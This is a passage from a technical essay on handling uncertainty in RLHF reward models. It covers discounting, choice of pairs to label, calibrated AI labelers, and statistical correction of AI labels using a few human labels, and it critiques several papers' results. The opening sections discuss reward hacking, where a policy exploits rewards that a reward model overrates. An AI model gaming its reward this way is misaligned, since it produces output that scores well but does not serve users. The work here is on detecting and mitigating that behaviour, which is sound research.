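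Another approach divides the reward instead of subtracting from it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses

discounted value = average value / (1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

where λ, α and β are fixed weights. In a grid world with squares that pay a misleading reward, this cut visits to those squares by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm. The other tests used two simulated walking robots. No experiment involved a language model or real annotators, and one of the three simulated annotators was deliberately erratic on the misleading squares. The uncertainty therefore pointed to the reward errors by design. The reported results also conflict. The paper puts the remaining gap between observed and true returns at 3.2, but its averages of 9.1 and −4.0 imply a gap of at least 13.1.

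Division is also a poor way to discount preference-trained rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. With λ = 2, α = 0.5 and no annotator disagreement, responses scored 2.0 ± 1.5 and 1.5 ± 0.3 have discounted values of 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting 3 from both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, but the discounted values become −0.4 and −1.2, so the more uncertain response now ranks higher.

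None of these corrections reliably catches a bad habit that the reward model confidently rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to look for such habits directly. During training, a language model reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and an AI judge applies them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the results improved. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method could miss a bias that the two models share, because it depends on the language model recognising a habit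 as bad.

### The cost of caution

A pessimistic rule can reject a good response merely because it is unusual. With k = 2, a response with an uncertainty of 1.5 must score 2.4 points more than one with an uncertainty of 0.3 to be chosen. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would have to prefer it about 92% of the time. An original poem or a shorter proof may fail this test even if most readers would like it better.

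An earlier method keeps the selected responses close to the policy's usual output. Yu and colleagues object that it penalises all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model overrates them, and so loses some of the benefit of generating more candidates. Their own method penalises only responses whose internal features are hard to predict, but it also measures how unusual a response is, not how many labels support its score. The penalty on unusual poems would stay the same even if annotators had carefully compared a thousand of them.

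An ensemble's spread or a Laplace interval narrows as labels accumulate, so the penalty can fall. Until then, users whose requests annotators rarely saw are likely to get the most conventional answers. Developers can reduce this effect by choosing k on held-out human judgements that include unusual but good responses. Most reasonable strengths of the variance penalty worked well in Coste and colleagues' tests, but in Yu and colleagues' tests the best balance between reward and typicality depended on the task.

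### Choosing which pairs people label

Pessimism avoids responses whose rewards are uncertain, but new labels can reduce that uncertainty. In the earlier example with two features, 990 labelled pairs differed in correctness and 10 in flattery. Labelling another 90 pairs that differ in correctness would barely change the standard error of the correctness weight, which would stay at about 0.07. If the 90 new pairs differed in flattery instead, the standard error of the flattery weight would fall from 0.63 to 0.20. For a response with five units of flattery, the typical error in the reward would then fall from 3.2 points to 1.0.

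Choosing pairs this way means selecting by epistemic uncertainty. With an ensemble, developers can compute each member's preference probability for a pair and ask people to label the pairs on which the members differ most. The entropy measure from the previous section gives the expected information from one more label. It was 0.53 bits for the two proofs, where plausible models were split between 90% and 10%, and less than 0.001 bits for the two letters of condolence. One more label on the proofs is therefore expected to provide over 500 times as much information as one on the letters. If a mathematician prefers the first proof, the chance that the next mathematician will agree rises from 50% to 82%.

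A common shortcut is to label the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, where the model's predicted preference is closest to even. The gap is zero for both the letters and the proofs, but the letters are a true tie, so more labels will leave their gap near zero and the rule will keep selecting them. If a dataset has many true ties, they could use up the whole labeling budget.

Selecting pairs with small estimated gaps also misses large errors. If the estimated gap is 3 with a standard error of 3, the model strongly favours one response, yet there is a 16% chance that people prefer the other. This pair would never be selected, although a few labels could correct a serious mistake.

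Selecting comparisons by epistemic uncertainty can also fail if the uncertainty estimates are poor. According to Coste and colleagues, Gleave and Irving tried to train language reward models with fewer labels by using an ensemble to choose comparisons, but the ensemble was unsuccessful. Its members shared a pretrained model, so they may have agreed on the pairs where they needed correction.

Comparing different language models, as Ding and colleagues did, may find such errors more reliably. But they tested this mainly on simulated people, and the comparison would miss errors that all the models share.

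Developers who choose pairs one at a time should also recalculate the uncertainty after each choice. Otherwise, the 100 most uncertain pairs may all test the same feature, and the first few labels would make the rest unnecessary.

### When to trust an AI labeler

An AI labeler's confidence can be used to decide which of its verdicts to keep. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a verdict only if the labeler's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the pair of responses goes to a stronger AI labeler with its own threshold. If the strongest labeler's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no AI label.

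They set the thresholds using a few hundred human-labelled pairs (500 in the main tests). Starting from a very high threshold, they count how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels and compute an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They lower the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays within the chosen limit.

Suppose the limit on the disagreement rate is 10%. If 20 of 300 accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, the observed rate is 6.7% and the upper bound is 8.9%, so the threshold can go lower. If 25 of 300 disagree, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper bound is 10.8%, so the threshold is too low. The upper bound allows for the chance that the calibration pairs were unusually easy.

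The resulting guarantee has two parts:

P(AI verdict agrees with people, given that the AI accepts the pair) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ

Here α is the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ is the risk that the calibration sample was misleading. In the tests, δ was 10%, so about nine in ten calibration samples should produce thresholds that meet the target.

The guarantee holds even if the labeler's confidence estimates are poor, but the method will then accept few pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's own probabilities were badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 22 points on one dataset. Jung and colleagues therefore showed the labeler five example judgements from each of five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced the error to 9.5 points. When the examples had random labels, the error still fell to 11.3 points, so most of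 the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

The researchers passed pairs from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 Turbo, and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Data | Target agreement | Share of pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
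| Chatbot conversations | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the chatbot pairs when it judged all of them. Accepting its verdicts only when it reported at least 85% confidence covered 95% of the pairs, but met the 85% agreement target in only 0.1% of the splits. For the 80% target, the full method cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every pair, because the cheaper models judged most of them. The three models are now obsolete, but the method works with any labeler, and a better one should be able to judge more pairs at the same target.

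This approach avoids a weakness of ensembles. Several AI labelers can all confidently make the same mistake, but the calibration pairs will reveal it if people disagree with the AI labels. The thresholds then rise, and the method accepts fewer pairs.

The guarantee assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on responses from one set of chatbots and judging responses from another. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits and judged only slightly fewer pairs. Reinforcement learning can cause a more harmful change, because it moves the policy towards whatever the labels overrate. To keep the guarantee, developers would need fresh human labels on randomly drawn pairs of the new policy's responses, since pairs chosen for their uncertainty would not represent the rest.

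The guarantee also limits how many accepted verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. With a 90% target, the wrong verdicts could all favour longer responses, and a reward model would learn that bias. A level of agreement that is adequate for comparing two chatbots may therefore be too low for training one.

The pairs without an AI label are natural candidates for human annotation, though they are harder for people too. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority's answer on these pairs, compared with 90.2% on pairs with an AI label. Most of the unlabelled pairs still had a clear favourite, so human labels would be informative, but a single label per pair would often record a minority view. Leaving these pairs out would remove many real disagreements from the training data.

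### Choosing between reward models

Developers can also use estimated reliability to decide which reward model should score a response. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2026) uses preference data to estimate how reliable each of several reward models is on different prompts. During policy training, it then selects one model for each prompt by Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible reliability for every model and picks the model with the highest draw. If one model's reliability is 0.70 ± 0.02 and another's is 0.65 ± 0.10, the second is chosen about 31% of the time. The method therefore keeps trying models whose reliability is uncertain, whereas a pessimistic rule would avoid them.

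Each response needs only one reward model's score, so routing takes less compute than running an ensemble. The paper reports that routing did better than single reward models, ensembles and earlier routing methods on tests of instruction following and reasoning. The method updates its reliability estimates with rewards from training, which lets it adapt as the policy changes. But these rewards are not new human judgements, so a reward model that the policy has learned to exploit could keep looking reliable.

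## Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs labelled by an AI and can afford human labels on 400 more. The obvious plan is to pool all the labels and train on the average loss:

pooled loss = (n × human-label loss + N × AI-label loss) / (n + N)

Pooling 400 human labels with 10,000 AI labels gives the human labels less than 4% of the weight, so almost all of the AI's bias remains. Lee and colleagues found no improvement from combining labels this way.

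### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The 400 human labels are more useful for measuring the AI's errors. The team has the AI label the same 400 pairs, which costs almost nothing, and compares the two sets of labels.

Take the earlier labeler that favours long responses. On the 10,000 pairs, it picks the longer response 55% of the time. On the 400 pairs with both kinds of label, it picks the longer one 56% of the time and people pick it 44% of the time. The AI overstates the preference for length by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 55% − 12% = 43%. In general,

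corrected average = AI average over N pairs − (AI average over n pairs − human average over the same n pairs)

Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimate is unbiased however poor the AI labels are, provided that the human-labeled and AI-labeled pairs come from the same source. The method estimates the choices of the annotators who supplied the human labels, so the estimate doesn't show any disagreement among them that was lost when their labels were pooled.

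The same subtraction works on a training loss:

corrected loss = AI-label loss over N pairs − (AI-label loss over n pairs − human-label loss over the same n pairs)

On average, the two AI terms cancel, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair adds nothing to the part in brackets if the AI and the annotator agree, because their losses are equal. If they disagree, the AI label's loss minus the annotator's is exactly m, the reward gap in favour of the annotator's choice. The corrected loss is therefore the AI-label loss minus 1/n times the sum of m over the disputed pairs.

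An ordinary label affects training less as the reward gap widens, but the correction has the same effect at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 0. A flexible reward model can therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by memorising the few disputed pairs. Developers have to prevent this, for instance by stopping training early or penalising large gaps.

### When the AI labels add anything

The correction removes bias but adds noise, because the 12-point error in the example is an estimate from 400 pairs. With unlimited AI labels, the corrected average has variance Var(human label − AI label)/n, while an average of human labels alone has variance Var(human label)/n.

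If each label is coded as 1 or 0, and people and the AI each choose 1 half the time, the human label has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the human and AI labels has a variance equal to the rate at which they disagree. When the AI agrees with people on 75% of pairs, a typical figure in the studies described earlier, that variance is also 0.25, so the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from the human labels alone. At 90% agreement, the variance falls to 0.10, and 100 human labels used to correct the AI labels give the same precision as 250 human labels used alone.

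A refinement gives the AI labels an adjustable weight λ:

corrected average = human average over n pairs + λ × (AI average over N pairs − AI average over n pairs)

The estimate is unbiased at any fixed λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI labels, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. For evenly split labels, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 75% agreement, 100 human labels combined with the AI labels give an estimate as precise as 133 human labels alone would, and at 90% agreement, as precise as 278 would.

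But the best λ has to be estimated from the same scarce human labels. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction with an estimated λ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for n = 20 and 0.10 for n = 100. A safer version estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Its thresholds are higher, at 0.35 for n = 20 and 0.14 for n = 100. If the AI labels are worthless, the safer version has 11% more variance than human labels alone for n = 20 and 2% more for n = 100.

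Real data can require more labels than these thresholds suggest. On a dataset of protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the safer version began to help only at about 20 labels. The simpler version helped from about 10, but its confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value in only 87% of trials with 20 labels. A developer with several hundred human labels is likely to lose little by using a weighted correction. The larger risk is expecting a gain that a mediocre AI labeler cannot provide.

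Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study the use of an AI judge to help estimate how often another model is right. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, unbiased correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI verdicts are available. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The most helpful judge of this kind accepts no wrong answers but rejects a quarter of the right ones. Its verdicts then have a squared correlation of 0.375 with the truth, so 100 human labels combined with many AI verdicts give as precise an estimate as 160 human labels alone. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit. This limit matters most to the developers of the strongest models, who have no better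 model to use as a judge.

Both results are about estimating a single average, so they apply only partly to training. Each training step uses an average called the gradient, which is the mean direction in which a batch of labels pushes the model's parameters. Mani and colleagues say that their result applies directly to the gradient, but that the effect of a noisier gradient on the finished model is harder to state exactly.

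The factor of two doesn't apply exactly to preference labels, because they don't record whether a model is right or wrong, but the calculation gives a similar result. Halving the number of human labels requires a squared correlation of 0.5 between AI and human labels, which means 85% agreement when labels are evenly split, but people often agree with each other on fewer than 80% of pairs.

Unbiased correction with AI labels is no better than using human labels alone once the reward model is close to people's true preference rates, assuming it can represent those rates exactly. The only unexplained variation in the human labels is then how each annotator happened to choose. If 70% of people prefer A, an AI labeler may predict that rate, but not whether a particular annotator is one of the 70%. Its labels therefore can't explain the remaining variation, and the best λ is zero. AI labels can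 still help while the reward model is far from the true rates, or if it is too simple to represent them.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues build the plain correction, with λ = 1, into direct preference optimisation. They also deal with a practical complication. The human comparisons may come from an older dataset whose responses another model wrote, and an AI labeler's errors on short, plain answers may differ from its errors on long ones. Their method, debiased DPO, therefore gives each human-labelled pair a weight:

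weight = (π_AI(y₁) / π_H(y₁)) × (π_AI(y₂) / π_H(y₂))

Here π_AI is the model that generated the responses in the AI-labelled set, and π_H is the model that generated those in the human-labelled set. A pair gets a weight of 4 if π_AI is twice as likely as π_H to generate each of its two responses, and a weight of 1/4 if π_AI is half as likely to generate each.

Such weights can easily become very large on long texts. If π_AI gives each of 200 words a probability 5% higher, the ratio for that response is about 17,000, and a single pair can then dominate the correction. The theory behind debiased DPO avoids this problem by assuming the ratios are bounded.

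Under that assumption, Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best. The bound has three terms. The first shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. The second shrinks as the number of human labels grows, and is smaller when the AI disagrees with people less often. The third comes from errors in the weights and also shrinks as disagreement falls.

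To test the method, the researchers simulated an AI labeler by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in datasets with known preferences. They then restored the true label on a random fifth of the pairs. They trained three policies, one on the pooled labels, one with debiased DPO and one on all the true labels. In a further test, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B supplied labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs.

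The table shows win rates against the starting policy for film reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. The win rates for summaries and dialogue are from the lower of two sampling temperatures.

| Task and AI labels | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
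| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI labeler | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first three rows overstate how well the method works, because their errors are random, whereas AI labelers tend to err in consistent directions. With a real AI labeler, debiased DPO closed a smaller share of the gap. Even in that test, a language model both supplied the "true" labels and judged the results.

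The experiments also did not include a policy trained on the human-labelled fifth alone, so they show that correction beats pooling but not that the AI labels contributed anything. By the arithmetic above, a fully weighted correction is noisier than human labels alone when the labeler is wrong 40% of the time. The experiments did not test the reweighting either, because the human-labelled pairs were a random sample of the same pool, so every weight should have been 1.

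Xia and colleagues propose a second method, debiased IPO, which estimates preference rates directly and does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. In one test on summaries, they used a better AI labeler, which agreed with the stand-in for people on 78% of pairs. The win rate was 77.6% with pooled labels, 79.0% with the correction and 84.3% with all true labels, so the correction closed only about a fifth of the gap.

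### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Every method so far insists on an unbiased estimate, which leaves it dependent on the noise in a few human labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, drop that requirement. At each training step, their method computes three gradients:

- h, from the human labels on n pairs
- f_n, from the AI labels on the same n pairs
- f_N, from the AI labels on N other pairs

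It then combines them with two adjustable weights:

gradient = f_n + a × (h − f_n) + b × (f_N − f_n)

The model learns from human labels alone when a = 1 and b = 0, and from the large AI-labelled set alone when a = 0 and b = 1. Setting a = 1 with any nonzero b gives the unbiased correction, with b serving as λ. The new option is to set a between 0 and 1, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the AI's bias in place. The weight b affects only the noise.

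The best a depends on two quantities. B is the size of the AI's bias, measured as the distance between the average gradient under AI labels and the average gradient under human labels. S is the part of the human labels' noise that the AI labels cannot predict:

S = σ² − C² / σ_f²

Here σ² is the variance of the human-label gradient from pair to pair, σ_f² is the same for the AI-label gradient, and C is the covariance between the two on the same pair. With unlimited AI labels and the best b, the expected squared error of the gradient is

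error = (1 − a)² × B² + a² × S/n

The first term is the remaining bias and the second is noise. The error is smallest at

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

where it equals a* × S/n. This is the same kind of compromise as partial pooling.

Suppose n = 100 and S = 0.64. An unbiased method cannot get its error below S/n = 0.0064, no matter how many AI labels it has. For a good AI labeler with B² = 0.0016, a* is 0.2 and the error falls to 0.0013. An unbiased method would need 500 human labels to match that. For a worse labeler with B² = 0.0576, a* is 0.9 and the error is 0.0058, about what an unbiased method would achieve with 11 more human labels. Training on the AI labels alone would give an error of 0.0016 with the good labeler and 0.0576 with the worse one. Most of the gain with the good labeler therefore comes from trusting its labels, and the human labels mainly protect against the labeler turning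 out to be bad.

Telling the two cases apart is difficult because nobody knows B in advance. The random error in a difference measured on 100 pairs has an expected square of at least 0.0064, four times the good labeler's B², so 100 pairs are too few to distinguish the good labeler from one with no bias. In most of the experiments, ABC-Align therefore adjusts a and b slightly after every step, in the direction that reduces an estimate of the error. To avoid counting noise as bias, it splits the human-labelled batch into halves and compares the gradient from one half with the AI's measured error on the other. The random errors of the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

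Frankel and colleagues prove that the average error over T steps approaches that of the best fixed a and b, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes new human-labelled pairs at every step. A real project reuses the same few hundred pairs, so the chance features of that sample never average out.

The formula also treats bias and noise as equally harmful, but they may not be once a policy trains on the reward. With a = 0.2, four fifths of the AI's bias remains, and the policy can exploit an error that is always in the same direction. B is also an average over all pairs, so a labeler that makes serious errors only on medical questions could have a small B. The method would then give little weight to the human labels that could correct those errors. The paper describes a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias during training.

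### How strong is the evidence for ABC-Align?

In their main reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs from the company Skywork. They treated a small share of the original labels as human and randomly reversed some of the rest to imitate an AI labeler. In the hardest setting, 1% of the labels (fewer than 800) counted as human and 20% of the AI labels were wrong. The reward model trained with ABC-Align was right on 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the human labels alone.

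The method was also the most accurate when the researchers trained a whole policy with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 5% human labels and 10% of the AI labels reversed, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction, 67% for pooled labels and 64% for human labels alone. Training on six times as many human labels, without AI labels, gave an accuracy of only 68%.

These figures raise some doubts. Random flips leave rankings intact, so a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pooled labels should have performed well despite them. Yet in the hardest setting pooling did at least 7 points worse than ABC-Align, which is nearly the same method when a is low. The 77% is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's experiments on the same model and data, where ABC-Align reached only about 68% with five times as many human labels and half as many flips.

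A further test used 5% human labels and replaced the random flips with labels from real models. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| AI labeler | Agreement with original labels | Human labels alone | Pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
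| GPT-2 Large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The AI labels in the last row came from an untrained scoring layer and matched the original labels no more often than chance. ABC-Align with these labels was still 5 points more accurate than using the human labels alone, so the extra accuracy cannot have come from information in the AI labels.

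One possible source is overfitting. The scoring layer has thousands of weights and learned from fewer than 4,000 human labels, so the human-only model may have fitted noise in those labels. Meaningless labels pull the reward gaps towards zero, much as a penalty on large weights does, and that can help an overfitted model. If this happened here, it may also explain part of the advantage in the other rows. A fair comparison would give the human-only model a well-chosen penalty too. The second row is also odd because ABC-Align did better with a labeler that agreed less often with the original labels.

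Some of the labels that count as human did not come from people. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the DPO experiment corrected simulated errors back towards GPT-4's judgement. Liu and colleagues, from the Skywork team, say the company trained its earlier reward models on a mixture of human preferences and automatically curated synthetic data. In a third experiment, on school mathematics, a program that checked answers replaced people.

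The mathematics still works for any trusted set of labels, but people are less predictable than GPT-4 or an answer checker, which makes S larger and the AI's bias harder to measure. A convincing test would use a current AI labeler, several hundred labels from real annotators, and new human judgements of the trained policy.

### Two pipelines that spend human labels selectively

The largest projects do not subtract anything. They use human labels to find, replace or discard bad AI labels.

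For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, people and language models checked labels over eight rounds, and the pool grew to about 1 million pairs. The annotators supplied what the paper calls a modest amount of labelling, following the strict protocol described earlier. Each round had the same steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labels from language models and test it on the pairs that people have labelled.
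2. For each human-labelled pair, retrieve similar unchecked pairs. A pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in up to eight. One that it gets right with 60% confidence brings in up to four, and one with 90% confidence brings in one.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

The second stage needed no human annotators. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team trained a separate reward model only on human-checked labels and used it as a filter. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling.

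In the end, 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Checking the pairs mattered as well as their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. A reward model trained on only about 290,000 of the checked pairs already beat the earlier best.

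Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues did not verify the reversed labels and acknowledge that some may be noisy or unrepresentative. Reversing labels that a group of models rejects can also erase minority opinions. The annotators worked from fixed guidelines for each pair, which Liu and colleagues say may not fully capture minority preferences either.

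In RLTHF, a method from Xu and colleagues, people correct only the AI labels that look wrong. A language model first labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs. If it scores the AI's preferred response much lower than the other, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably a mistake. People correct the most suspicious labels, the researchers retrain the reward model, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues report that, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% as many human labels.

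RLTHF saves far more human labelling than unbiased correction could at the same level of agreement, because it uses human labels where they are most likely to change something. But its reward model flags only labels that break the pattern, so it misses a consistent bias, such as an AI labeler favouring long responses throughout. Skywork's first stage is less exposed to this problem because it selects pairs on which the reward model disagrees with people.

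Labels collected this way also cannot simply go into the correction formulas, because those need a random sample. Suppose a reward model flags 1,000 of 10,000 AI labels as suspicious. People check all 1,000 and find 600 wrong. They also check a random 900 of the other 9,000 and find 90 wrong. In total, 690 of the 1,900 checked labels are wrong, or 36%. But each label in the random sample represents ten, so the 90 errors found there represent about 900 among the 9,000. The AI's true error rate is therefore about (600 + 900) / 10,000 = 15%.

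With the budget split this way, checking the flagged pairs repairs 600 labels directly. The random sample shows what kinds of error the flags missed. If each of its pairs is counted ten times, the sample can also be used to correct for errors in the unchecked labels.
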